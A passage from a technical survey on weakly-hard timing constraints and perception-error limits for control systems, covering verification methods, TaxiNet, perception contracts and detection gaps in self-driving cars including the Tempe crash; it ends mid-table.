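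There are too many sequences of hits and misses to check one by one. Over 100 steps there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and a loose limit permits a large share of them. The usual solution is to track sets of states. A reachable set contains every state the plant could be in at a given step, and software replaces it with a slightly larger set that has a simpler shape, such as a box. The plant is safe if the enlarged sets stay within the bound, but the check is inconclusive if they don't.

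The tutorial compares three ways to do this. The first replaces A_H and A_M with one matrix whose entries are ranges wide enough to cover both. This ignores the limit on misses and allows matrices that correspond to neither a hit nor a miss. The second keeps a separate set for each possible length of the current run of misses, and merges sets only when a hit ends the run. The third computes the result of every permitted sequence exactly for a few steps, then encloses the results in boxes, one for each length of run, and repeats from there.

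Xu and colleagues tried all three methods on their four systems with up to three misses in a row over 150 steps. The first method's bounds grew without limit for every system except a simple electrical circuit, where it worked with only one of the four ways of handling misses. The second worked for the circuit in every case but for none of the other systems. Only the third gave usable bounds across the systems, but some configurations needed such long exact stretches that the analysis took more than an hour.

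The third method also shows, in a realistic model, that a system can remain stable when its safety can no longer be guaranteed. A model racing car gets a new command every 20 milliseconds, with zero substituted for any missed command. Its deviation, measured across sideways position and heading, must stay below 0.01. With at most one miss in a row, the bound on the joint spectral radius is 0.944 and the deviation is at most 0.0070. With two in a row, the bound on the radius rises only to 0.959, so the car is still stable, but the bound on the deviation rises to 0.0169, above the limit. Xu and colleagues point out that the true deviation may be smaller, but an engineer who needs a guarantee would still have to forbid the second miss or redesign the controller.

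In the scheduling paper, Xu and colleagues fix the permitted deviation for each plant and, for every window of up to six steps, search for the loosest limit on misses that keeps the plant within that deviation. They use hold as the substitute and follow each plant for 100 steps, or two seconds. The table gives the largest number of misses they could show to be safe, converted from their counts of hits. The first row applies the same search to the example with one number.

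| Plant | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example with one number | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Electrical circuit | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model racing car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DC motor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Car suspension | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Cruise control | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

For four of the five real plants, the whole row reduces to a cap on consecutive misses: two for the circuit, one for the racing car, three for the motor and four for the cruise control. The circuit, for instance, is safe under (2, 3), which covers every sequence that its other entries allow. A single cap would describe the suspension badly. Its row is the same as the example's, and it passes with three misses in five steps but not with two in three, which suggests that it can tolerate a fairly long burst of misses if it then has time to settle.

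The bounds from this method are often too cautious, so the tutorial also describes a statistical shortcut. The software draws random sequences that obey the limit, takes their largest deviation as an estimate, and tests it on further random sequences. If a sequence has a larger deviation, the software raises the estimate and tests again. In one small case, with at most two misses in any three steps over a horizon of five steps, the first two sequences gave an estimate of 0.0482. The next round included a sequence with the true maximum deviation, 0.3157, which is more than six times as large.

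That case had only 24 permitted sequences. Over 100 steps, a random sample could easily miss the worst sequence, and the test only shows that a randomly drawn sequence is very likely to stay within the bound. Xu and colleagues therefore use the shortcut to find promising limits, then check the resulting schedule with an exact method.

### Nonlinear plants and neural-network controllers

All of these calculations use linear models. *Formal Verification of Weakly-Hard Systems*, by Huang, Li and Zhu, covers plants whose equations contain polynomials and aims to prove safety for unlimited time instead of a hundred steps. It assumes that the last command stays in force after a miss.

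Their argument has the same form as the proof for the (3, 5) limit above. They look for a set of starting states from which every permitted sequence of k steps keeps the plant within its safe region and ends with the plant back in the set. Because the plant is back in the set, the same guarantee covers the next k steps, and so on forever. In the example with one number, the set is every deviation between −1 and 1.

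The check is stricter than necessary because it includes some sequences that the limit forbids. Two blocks that each obey the limit can break it where they join. For example, HHMMM followed by MMMHH puts six misses in a row. The example plant survives even this sequence, since the first two hits reduce the deviation to 0.25 and the six misses then raise it to only 2.85. Another plant might fail the check because of a forbidden sequence.

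Huang and colleagues keep the calculation manageable by enclosing the reachable states in a ball around the operating point and tracking only the ball's radius. This requires a Lipschitz constant for the controller, which caps how much the command can change for a given change in the state. After a miss, the constant limits how far the old command can be from the one the controller would have sent.

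Huang and colleagues note that other researchers can calculate such a constant for neural networks with various common activation functions, so the controller may be a trained network that chooses the action itself. But if a network's output changes sharply with its input, its constant is large, and the ball may grow too fast for the method to prove anything.

They also assume that if the controller meets every deadline, the plant is safe and its deviation shrinks at a known exponential rate or faster. They consider this reasonable, since a controller that fails without missing deadlines would also fail when it misses some, but they concede that finding the rate is not trivial. For a neural network, finding it may well be the harder part of the job.

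This analysis also covers only a network that is sometimes late, and assumes that every output arriving on time is the correct command. In the tutorial, Xu and colleagues also consider errors in networks that estimate the state. They assume that each estimate may be off by up to a set amount, such as 20 percent, and calculate how far the set of possible states can spread. But that model allows every estimate to be wrong within that limit, so it doesn't restrict how the errors follow one another.

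### What the calculation takes for granted

The first requirement is an accurate model, and small errors in it can matter. In the example, if a miss multiplied the deviation by 1.6 instead of 1.5, three misses in a row would take it to 4.10, and the (3, 5) limit would no longer be safe. A designer can guard against this by calculating with the worst plausible values, but the resulting limit will be tighter.

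A linear model is also accurate only near the state it was derived for. The racing-car model assumes nearly straight driving, so its limit may not apply to a sharp bend. An experiment by Vreman and colleagues is somewhat encouraging. They ran the same controller on a linear model of the Furuta pendulum and on the real device, which is unstable and strongly nonlinear, and judged the simulations representative enough to draw conclusions about performance.

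The model also includes the starting state and the disturbances. If the deviation starts at 2 instead of 1, two misses in a row are enough to raise it to 4.5. If a disturbance adds 0.5 to the deviation at every step, the controller can hold it at 1 as long as there are no misses, but three in a row raise it to 2, 3.5 and then 5.75. A limit calculated for calm conditions may therefore be too loose for rough ones.

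Changing the sampling period also changes the limit. If the loop in the example ran twice as fast, the plant would drift by a factor of only about 1.22 between steps, and it could go six steps without a command instead of three. Each step would last half as long, though, so the plant could go hardly any longer without a command.

The calculation also depends on what the actuator receives in place of a missing output. If it receives the previous command or zero, the engineer can write down the matrix A_M in advance. A wrong output that arrives on time could be almost any command, so no single matrix describes it.

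Finally, the calculation covers every sequence that the limit permits and gives them all equal weight. Its result doesn't depend on how often the worst sequence occurs, or on whether the misses in it are independent or have a common cause. This is an advantage when misses come in groups. Maggio and colleagues observe that a computation that ran late because of its input may well run late again, since the next input will be similar. If the plant is safe with two misses in a row, it doesn't matter how likely the second one becomes after the first.

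Because the calculation doesn't account for probability, an engineer may have to reject a cheap processor or a slow but accurate program over a sequence that would almost never happen. The engineer also can't tell from the calculation how often a component will break the limit.

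## Applying the limits to wrong outputs instead of late ones

A missed deadline is easy to detect, and the engineer chooses in advance what the actuator receives instead. Neither is true of a wrong output, which the actuator carries out however large the error is.

The single-state plant from the previous section, x[k+1] = 1.5x[k] + u[k], is safe with three misses in any five steps, but one wrong command can push its deviation past the boundary of 4. Suppose the deviation is 1.5. The correct command, −1.5, lowers it to 0.75, and a miss with the zero rule raises it to 2.25. A wrong command of 2.25 raises it to 4.5, and even a limit of one error in a thousand steps would allow that command.

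An engineer could clamp the command to a maximum size, but the plant needs strong commands to recover. After three misses its deviation is 3.375, and the proof for the (3, 5) limit assumes that the controller can then apply −3.375. An actuator with that range can also apply +3.375 by mistake, which would take the plant from 1 to 4.88. With a clamp at 2, one wrong command takes it from 1 to 3.5 at most. But the clamp also weakens correct commands, so the plant then needs five of them to get back below 1, and the loosest safe limit is one wrong command in any six steps.

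Errors and misses can also combine. With hold, a miss straight after a wrong output repeats the wrong command. If the plant starts with no deviation, a wrong command of 1 followed by two misses takes the deviation to 1, 2.5 and then 4.75. A system could breach its boundary this way while staying within separate limits on errors and on misses. With zero, the same sequence ends at 2.25.

### A threshold, a cap and a count

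Now suppose that the model supplies an estimate and a simple controller computes the command. If the estimate is off by e, the command is off by the same amount, and the next deviation is

x[k+1] = 0.5x[k] − e[k]

The worst errors push the plant further in the direction it has already gone. If the remaining estimates are exact, the size of the largest error determines which limits are safe.

| Largest error | A safe limit |
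|---|---|
| 2 | none needed, every estimate may be wrong |
| 2.33 | (2, 3) |
| 3 | (1, 2) |
| 3.5 | (1, 3) |
| more than 4 | none is enough |

Errors of up to 2 don't need to be counted, because each step halves the deviation and the error then adds at most 2, so a deviation within 4 stays within 4. An error of more than 4 can breach the boundary even if the plant is at its operating point.

Real estimates are never exact, so the specification also needs a threshold below which an error doesn't count. Errors below the threshold still affect the plant. If they can be as large as 0.5, they alone can hold the deviation at 1, and the largest tolerable error under the (1, 2) limit falls from 3 to 2.75. With a threshold of 1, it falls to 2.5. But if the threshold is very low, nearly every step would count as an error and no real network would meet the limit.

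The right threshold can also differ between estimated quantities. Xu and colleagues consider a machine in which several networks share one processor and each estimates a different part of the plant's state. An error in one variable may affect safety much more than an error in another, so they give the larger, more accurate networks to the variables that matter most.

Applying any threshold requires the true value. Engineers can often get it during testing from a simulator or a more precise instrument, but it isn't available in service, where the network's job is to estimate it. A limit on errors can therefore be checked only on recordings, unless a separate monitor flags suspected errors while the system runs so that they count as detected misses.

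### Soft errors in processors

Processors can also produce wrong outputs without reporting an error. Radiation, for example, can cause a soft error, which corrupts a calculation without damaging the chip. *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses permitted deadline misses to make time for catching wrong results, but doesn't set a limit on the wrong results themselves.

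The paper considers two kinds of check. Built-in checks, such as a timer that detects when a program has hung, take little time, and the paper assumes that they catch 70 percent of soft errors on average. Running the program twice and comparing the results takes at least twice as long, but the paper assumes that it catches them all. If either check finds an error, the task runs again at once.

In their example, a controller with a deadline every 10 units of time shares a processor with three more frequent tasks, and every task needs 1 unit per run. The other three tasks take up 8 of the first 10 units, so the controller has time to run twice but not a third time if the two results differ. It therefore can't use this check with a hard deadline, but it can if the plant tolerates two misses in any ten steps.

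Liang and colleagues tested the idea on 50 computer-generated sets of eight tasks. They measured coverage, the probability that a soft error is either detected or falls in idle time. When the tasks needed less than 40 percent of processor time, coverage reached 100 percent with or without permitted misses. Above 40 percent, permitted misses raised coverage, but at 90 percent there was too little spare time for either approach to achieve much.

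Like REPOSE, the defence against attackers described earlier, the method turns a wrong output into a possible miss. It assumes at most one soft error in each full cycle of the schedule, which Liang and colleagues say covers the vast majority of cases.

That assumption is much harder to defend for a neural network, and the strongest check doesn't carry over. A network that runs twice on the same image will normally give the same answer both times, so comparing the runs won't reveal a mistake, and a third run would only repeat it. To catch the mistake, the system needs to compare the answer with one from a different source, such as another sensor or a network with other training, and the two could still be wrong at the same time.

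### A rough estimate now or a better one later

Sometimes the designer can choose between a wrong output and a late one. Xu and colleagues study a car that uses edge-cloud computing, running a small network on board and a larger one on a remote server. The small network takes 0.02 seconds and has an error of about 43 percent. The large one has an error of about 21 percent, but it takes 0.1 seconds, plus another 0.1 seconds for the data to travel to the server and back.

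The experiment simulated a model racing car that had to brake to a standstill, with 500 runs of 1.5 seconds for each way of combining the networks. The score below measures how far the car's speed strayed from the ideal as it braked, so lower is better.

| Estimates used | Average score |
|---|---|
| Small network on board | 113.57 |
| Large network in the cloud | 41.04 |
| Both | 27.38 |

The combined controller acts on the quick estimate first. When the better one arrives, it switches to a weighted average of the two resulting commands, with weights that Xu and colleagues tuned by trial. The combination isn't always the best choice. In a second experiment, where lower scores are better, the cloud alone scored 21.36 and the combination 24.23 with a cloud delay of 0.02 seconds. When the delay doubled, the cloud's score rose to 42.66, while the combination's rose only to 24.85.

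These scores are only loosely related to safety. They divide each difference in speed by the ideal speed, which approaches zero as the car stops, so small differences near the end count heavily. The simulation also drew each estimation error independently. The small network's errors might do more damage on a real road, where they could come in bursts.

Still, the experiment shows that lateness and inaccuracy are partly interchangeable. If a car is travelling at 20 metres a second, an accurate estimate of where it was 0.2 seconds ago is 4 metres off its current position.

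The plant with one number allows an exact comparison of missing and wrong outputs. Under the zero rule, a missing output has the same effect as an estimate of zero, which is wrong by exactly the deviation, so a rough estimate is better than none whenever its error is smaller than the deviation. At a deviation of 3, an estimate that is off by 2 leads to a deviation of 3.5 at worst, while a miss leads to 4.5. At a deviation of 0.5, an estimate with the same error could lead to 2.25, while a miss leads to only 0.75. The damage from an error therefore depends on the plant's deviation when the error occurs, which a count of errors leaves out.

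### Safe output sequences for a taxiing aircraft

A specification can instead describe which sequences of outputs are safe. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate such a description without analysing the network. It applies the method to TaxiNet, an experimental 24-layer network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle of its heading, and a separate controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction.

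The method takes as input a model of the controller, a model of how the aircraft moves, and the safety requirement. Both models have a finite number of states, so Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the distance into three bands (left, centre and right) and the heading into another three, which gives nine possible estimates. The controller maps each estimate to a command to go straight, left or right.

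They first check that the aircraft is safe if every estimate is correct, which rules out faults in the controller itself. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Let the estimates take any value at every step, and mark every state in which the aircraft breaks the safety requirement.
2. Work backwards, and also mark each state from which the aircraft could reach a marked state before the next estimate has a chance to prevent it.
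3. Hide whatever the future monitor will not be able to observe, such as the true position, and merge the states that it can no longer tell apart. If any state in a merged group is unsafe, the whole group counts as unsafe.
4. Add the estimates that can never occur at a given point, with no restriction on what follows them.
5. Delete the unsafe states and every move that leads to them.

The result is an automaton like those for weakly-hard constraints, except that it reads estimates instead of hits and misses. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that, when the true positions stay visible, this automaton is the weakest assumption about the network, meaning that it permits every sequence that keeps the aircraft safe.

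With three distance bands the automaton has seven states. Each corresponds to one true position and heading.

| Aircraft's true state | Safe commands |
|---|---|
| Centre, aligned | any |
| Centre, heading left | straight or right |
| Centre, heading right | straight or left |
| Left, aligned | straight or right |
| Left, heading left | right only |
| Right, aligned | straight or left |
| Right, heading right | left only |

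Suppose the aircraft is aligned on the centre line, and TaxiNet wrongly reports "left of the line, heading right" at every step. The controller responds by going straight, so the aircraft stays aligned on the line, and the automaton accepts this burst of errors however long it lasts. If TaxiNet reports "centre, heading left" instead, the controller turns right, and the aircraft ends up to the right of the line and heading away from it. It now needs to turn left, but only three of the nine possible estimates make the controller do that. If the next estimate is "centre, aligned", the aircraft goes straight and breaks the safety requirement after two errors.

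No (m, k) limit can separate these two cases, since it would have to allow an endless run of errors and also forbid a run of two.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also ran the algorithm with the true position left visible. This gives a requirement for each true state, which engineers can test on single images. For example, if the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right and heading more than 11.66 degrees to the right, the network's estimate may be wrong, but it must be one of the three that lead to a left turn. They report that their industrial partner uses these conditions to help derive requirements for the network.

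The automata stay small as the distance bands get finer. With 101 bands, TaxiNet has 303 possible outputs, and the automaton has 301 states, compared with 92,709 in the combined model of controller and aircraft. Computing the automaton took 82 seconds on a laptop.

A more serious problem is how often a real network breaks the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images and calculated the chance that a monitor based on the automaton would stop the aircraft. That chance approaches 100 percent as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. It rises because the network errs often; in their published model, when the aircraft was heading to the right, the network recognised this only 52 percent of the time. If errors at successive steps are independent, the model's frequencies give about an 8 percent chance that the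 monitor stops an aircraft within two steps of starting on the centre line.

The monitor also depends on a simplified model, in which the aircraft starts in a known place and does exactly what the controller commands. The aircraft's position can therefore be calculated from the commands without a camera, and the seven-state automaton amounts to such a calculation. If the model included the wind and uneven ground that real aircraft meet, the same estimates could leave the aircraft in several places, and the third step of the algorithm would rule out any estimate that was dangerous in even one of them. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that the set of permitted sequences can end up empty.

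### Requirements that span several video frames

Counting errors is also awkward when one output describes many things. A camera frame may show five pedestrians, and a detector may get four of them right. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) presents Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, a formal language for such outputs. Its formulas can refer to individual objects, the times of frames, and regions of the image and how they overlap.

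One of their motivating cases is the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber test vehicle's sensors detected a pedestrian, but its software didn't settle on what kind of object she was, so the car could not predict her path. An example requirement is that the software must give a new object a class, such as "cyclist", within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. In a short sequence from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, a detector breaks this requirement when it relabels a cyclist as a pedestrian in the third frame.

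If that is too strict, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest requiring a correct class in at least four of five frames. Applied to every five consecutive frames, this is a (1, 5) limit on each object separately. Suppose a detector misclassifies one pedestrian in the first frame and another in the third. Each pedestrian has one error in five frames, which is within the limit. But two of the five frames contain an error, so the detector would break a (1, 5) limit that counted frames with any error.

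The logic can also express checks that need no true values. For example, objects should not jump across the scene between frames, and a car's outline should overlap its outline in the next frame. If an object's label changes from cyclist to pedestrian, at least one of the two labels is wrong, and a program can detect that without knowing which. Hekmatnejad and colleagues used such checks to find inconsistent labels in public driving datasets. But the checks miss consistent errors, such as a detector labeling a cyclist as a pedestrian in every frame.

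The tool works on recordings, not in a moving car. Checking a formula can take a lot of computing time unless the formula uses only a simpler part of the language. An engineer would also have to derive the numbers from a model of the car, because the logic offers no way to choose them.

### Error bounds that depend on the plant's state

A perception contract limits how large an error may be in each state of the plant, not how many errors occur. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) starts from an invariant, a condition such as "the car is within its lane" that remains true at every step if perception is perfect. The contract is a set of pairs, each a true value and an estimate. A pair belongs in the contract only if acting on the estimate preserves the invariant. If every estimate satisfies the contract, the invariant continues to hold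 at every step.

This divides the safety argument in two. Software can prove that the car is safe if the network satisfies the contract. Testing has to support the claim that the network does satisfy it, because a proof would require a mathematical description of which images correspond to which true positions, and none exists.

Astorga and colleagues say that a lane-keeping contract naturally allows larger errors in the middle of the lane than at the edge. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found nearly the opposite. The safe error bounds it calculated for a small electric vehicle in a simulated lane four metres wide shrank to almost nothing near the middle.

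The two differ because they use different invariants. Hsieh and colleagues required that the vehicle's tracking error, which combines offset and heading, never increase. The plant whose state is a single number shows the effect. The table gives the largest permitted error in the harmful direction.

| Deviation | To stay within 4 | Never to increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
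| 4 | 2 | 2 |

When the deviation is zero, any error increases it, so the stricter invariant permits none. Hsieh and colleagues regard this as less of a problem, since a car centered in its lane and pointing straight ahead is hardly in danger. But anyone who used their bounds as a requirement would be demanding the most accuracy when the car is safest.

To find the bounds, they divided the vehicle's possible offsets and headings into cells, 0.3 metres by 3 degrees in one version. They collected at least 300 simulated camera images for each cell and ran them through LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings. For each cell they fitted LaneNet's typical bias and calculated the smallest departure from it that could make the tracking error grow, so any estimate that departs by less is safe.

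They then checked what share of LaneNet's estimates were close enough. At the finest cell size, the share exceeded 90 percent in several cells, and it rose when the test images showed only two-lane roads. The share was very low along a band of cells in which the vehicle's offset and heading cancelled each other out.

*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds of this kind to control robots from camera images. It fits a curve that estimates the largest perception error in each state, then chooses a path and a controller that keep the robot safe as long as no error exceeds the curve. Because the bound varies from place to place, the robot can detour through an area where its camera works well.

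The controller broke a safety constraint in 1.6 percent of 750 simulated car runs, compared with 6.5 percent for a controller designed as if perception were perfect and 56 percent for one that sought out good views but kept no safety margin. Some of the data can lie above the fitted curve, and Leeman and colleagues say the curve is most reliable near the conditions in which they collected the data. The guarantee is therefore weaker in a new place until someone recalibrates the curve there.

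### Four specifications for one lane

The plant with one number can stand for a car in the lane that Hsieh and colleagues used. If the unit is half a metre, the boundary at 4 is the edge of the lane, 2 metres from the middle. Suppose the deviation has just fallen from 2 to 1 after a correct estimate. Four specifications then apply to what the network does next:

- a plain (1, 5) limit, which counts an estimate as wrong if it is off by more than 0.5
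- a temporal-logic requirement that adds a check to the same limit: the estimated position must not jump by more than 3 between frames
- an automaton that accepts any outputs that would keep the car in its lane, given where it started
- a contract that permits an error of up to 4 minus half the true deviation

| What happens | Result | (1, 5) limit | Temporal logic | Automaton | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
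| Every estimate is 1 too low | drifts to 2, safe | broken | broken | kept | kept |
| One estimate is 4.5 too low | reaches 5, breach | kept | broken | broken | broken |
| Two estimates in a row are 2 too low | peaks at 3.25, safe | broken | broken | kept | kept |
| A gust adds 2, then one estimate is 3 too low | reaches 4.5, breach | kept | kept | kept | broken |

The plain limit gives the wrong result in all four cases. It rejects the two harmless sequences because they contain too many errors, and accepts the two dangerous ones because each contains only one. A cap on the size of errors would fix the second row. The check for jumps catches the same error without needing the true position, but the temporal-logic requirement still rejects both harmless sequences.

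The automaton fails only when the gust moves the car. It calculates the car's position from the commands, so it still places the car at a deviation of 1 when the true deviation is 3, and therefore treats an estimate of 0 as harmless.

The contract gives the right answer every time, but only because it uses the true deviation, which the car doesn't have on the road, and because the plant is very simple. For a real vehicle, engineers have to choose an invariant that software can prove, and the resulting contract may forbid harmless errors.

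Current networks may not be able to meet a contract at every step, as it requires. Even if 95 percent of LaneNet's estimates met the bound in a good cell, a loop running at 10 steps a second would break it about once every two seconds. Most of those breaks would probably be harmless, since a slightly larger tracking error would still leave the vehicle far from the edge of the lane. An engineer could therefore adapt the plain window limits in the table by counting only the estimates that break the contract, capping how badly they may break it, and working out how many of them the plant can tolerate in any k steps.

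## Road vehicles: how long a detector may miss an object

A self-driving car's planning software works from a list of the objects around the car. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, the list still arrives on time, but the pedestrian isn't on it. *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for these errors, calls them silent because the planner receives no signal that anything is missing.

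A window limit suits missed objects better than most wrong outputs because the effect of a miss is easier to predict than that of, for example, a wrong steering command, which could take almost any value. When the detector misses an object, a tracker can estimate the object's position for a while by extrapolating its past motion, much as the hold rule fills in for a late command. Once the tracker drops the object, the car drives as if the road were clear.

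### Following another car

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Andrea Piazzoni and colleagues, tests the effect of such gaps in simulation. Piazzoni and colleagues ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system, in the LGSVL driving simulator. Apollo normally builds its list of objects from sensor data. They instead took the simulator's true list, altered it with an error model, and gave it to Apollo. This let them choose the errors exactly while Apollo's own planner still made the decisions.

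In the first scenario, the car approaches another vehicle on a straight road and follows it to a red light. The vehicle ahead averages 7, 10 or 15 metres a second. A Markov chain with two states, detected and undetected, determines when that vehicle disappears from the list. At each step, the chain switches state with a probability that depends only on its current state. The experimenters set the share of time the vehicle is detected and the average time the chain stays in a state, up to 10 seconds. They ran each setting at least 30 times.

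With these two settings, the same detection rate can come with gaps of very different lengths. A detector picks up a vehicle 75 percent of the time if detected stretches average 0.6 seconds and gaps average 0.2 seconds, and also if they average 3 seconds and 1 second. In a chain like this, the chance that a gap lasts longer than t seconds is about e^(−t/L), where L is the average gap length in seconds. About one gap in 22,000 lasts more than two seconds in the first case, and about one in seven in the second.

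The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75 percent, then levelled off. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect. Even when Apollo detected the vehicle only a small part of the time, it could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough. Piazzoni and colleagues don't state a longest safe gap, and any such limit would apply only to Apollo's planner at the speeds they tested.

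### A pedestrian crossing the road

In the second scenario, a pedestrian is either standing in the road or crossing it away from a crosswalk. Piazzoni and colleagues first added random errors to the pedestrian position given to Apollo, with standard deviations of up to 12 percent in distance and 1.5 degrees in direction. These errors made little difference to safety. With the standing pedestrian, the car failed even with perfect perception, which they attribute to a weakness in the planner.

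They then let Apollo detect the crossing pedestrian correctly in every frame, but made it lose track of her at random. After each loss, Apollo treats the next detection as a new object with no history, so it can't calculate her speed. The car became less safe as losses became more frequent. When the chance of a loss in each frame approached one half, so that a track lasted about two frames on average, Apollo could not predict the pedestrian's path and did not brake.

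This reverses the earlier result, in which frequent short interruptions were easier to handle than rare long ones. According to Piazzoni and colleagues, the reason is that the vehicle ahead is always in the car's path, while the pedestrian's path only crosses it later. A single detection of a vehicle straight ahead can be enough reason to brake, but for a pedestrian who has not yet reached the lane, the car also needs an estimate of her speed and direction.

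Following a vehicle therefore requires a limit on how many frames in a row the detector may miss. Predicting a pedestrian's path requires a minimum run of good frames, as in the RowHit limits described earlier, because the software needs successive frames to calculate the pedestrian's speed. A car that drives in town needs both limits.

### The crash in Tempe

Piazzoni and colleagues based the lost tracks on the 2018 Tempe crash, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the vehicle's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour, or 20 metres a second.

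| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown | static, partly in the car's way |
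| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, so a limit on missed frames would not have revealed the problem. Whenever her label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It then treated her as static, or predicted that she would do what objects with her new label usually do, such as ride along the lane. The software detected the danger only when she was already in the car's path.

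By then it was too late to stop. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Under those limits, by a rough calculation, the car needed at least about 42 metres to stop from 20 metres a second. It was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, but only about 22 metres away when the software recognised the emergency.

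The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned about false alarms. Since the software's maximum braking could no longer prevent the collision, it only sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

According to the NTSB, the system's design also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking down from about six seconds before impact until one second before. The Nation Thailand reported that the agency named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

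Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. It also simulated the crash with a newer version, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. That version contained several changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much the retained history helped. Still, a car that keeps the history can tolerate label changes that would be dangerous for one that discards it. An engineer therefore can't specify tolerable errors for a detector without knowing how the tracker uses its output.

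### Fourteen missed frames

*The missing link*, by Rick Salay and colleagues, derives a limit on missed frames for a car that must stop behind a stationary one. The car drives at up to 40 kilometres an hour, or 11.1 metres a second, and its LiDAR detector, PointPillars, processes 10 frames a second.

Normally, the car brakes at a comfortable 2.01 metres per second squared and stops 4 metres short of the obstacle. From full speed, it starts braking about 35 metres away and brakes for 5.5 seconds, which is at most 55 complete frames.

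If the stationary car disappears from the list of objects, the moving car stops braking and may accelerate at up to 3.02 metres per second squared. When the stationary car reappears, the moving car can brake at no more than 2.86 metres per second squared. At a speed of v metres per second, it then needs v²/(2 × 2.86) metres to stop. The interruption is hazardous if the remaining distance is shorter than that.

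Using physics and simulation, Salay and colleagues found that the shortest hazardous interruption lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 metres from the obstacle. A quick calculation confirms this figure. When the interruption begins, the car has slowed to about 7.9 metres a second. After accelerating for 0.48 seconds, it is travelling at 9.4 metres a second, 15.5 metres from the obstacle, and needs 15.4 metres to stop.

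The limit has to protect the car at the worst moment, but the same equations allow longer interruptions at other moments. An interruption that starts just as braking should begin can last about 1.2 seconds, assuming the car keeps to its speed limit. One that starts when the car has slowed to 2 metres a second, 5 metres from the obstacle, can last about 0.7 seconds.

The remaining steps turn this time into a number of frames:

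1. At 10 frames a second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to 5 frames.
2. The tracker drops an object only after the detector has missed it in 9 consecutive frames.
3. A hazardous interruption therefore requires at least 5 + 9 = 14 missed frames.

The car can still stop in time if the detector misses the obstacle in at most 13 of the 55 frames, written as a (13, 55) limit in the notation for window limits.

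The limit is stricter than necessary. For example, two separate groups of nine missed frames total 18, but Salay and colleagues consider this pattern harmless because of the tracker. Forbidding only runs of 14 or more missed frames would be too permissive, though, since they say some sequences without such a run are also hazardous. Later work, including a monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), has reused the figures.

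Nine of the 14 frames come from the tracker extrapolating the object's position. That is reasonable for a stationary car, whose position is easy to extrapolate. A pedestrian may stop or turn around, so her extrapolated position could be wrong after nine frames, and the allowance for pedestrians should probably be smaller.

The road surface also affects how long a detector may miss an object. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculate that the stopping distance from 30 miles an hour, with a reaction time of one second, is 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. A frame limit worked out for a dry road could therefore be too loose in the rain.

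Vassilev and colleagues' own test allows no gaps. A simulated car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles an hour, and five object detectors each give a probability that the sign is there. The average must reach 0.75 before the car comes within its stopping distance, and then stay there or higher. They point out that a sudden drop might make the car stop braking too soon. Their rule is easier to check than a 14-frame limit, but it would reject brief gaps that a tracker could bridge.

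In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), gaps of about the length that Salay and colleagues calculated caused collisions. When a car on a highway failed to detect the car ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, emergency braking began an average of 0.6 seconds late, and 27.3 percent of runs ended in a collision. In stop-and-go traffic there were fewer collisions, but the cars came within a metre of each other in 34.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.3 percent when perception worked normally.

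The highway collisions happened after the detector had found the vehicle ahead again, because the controller treated it as a new object. A gap in detection can therefore affect the controller after the gap ends, and a label change had a similar lasting effect in Tempe. A limit that counts only missed frames leaves out the time the software needs to recover.

### From a frame limit to a crash probability

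Salay and colleagues then estimated how often the detector would miss 14 or more frames in one approach. They tested it on KITTI LiDAR scans of scenes with a car ahead. They treated crowded scenes separately because they expected the detector to miss more cars there.

| | Uncrowded scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
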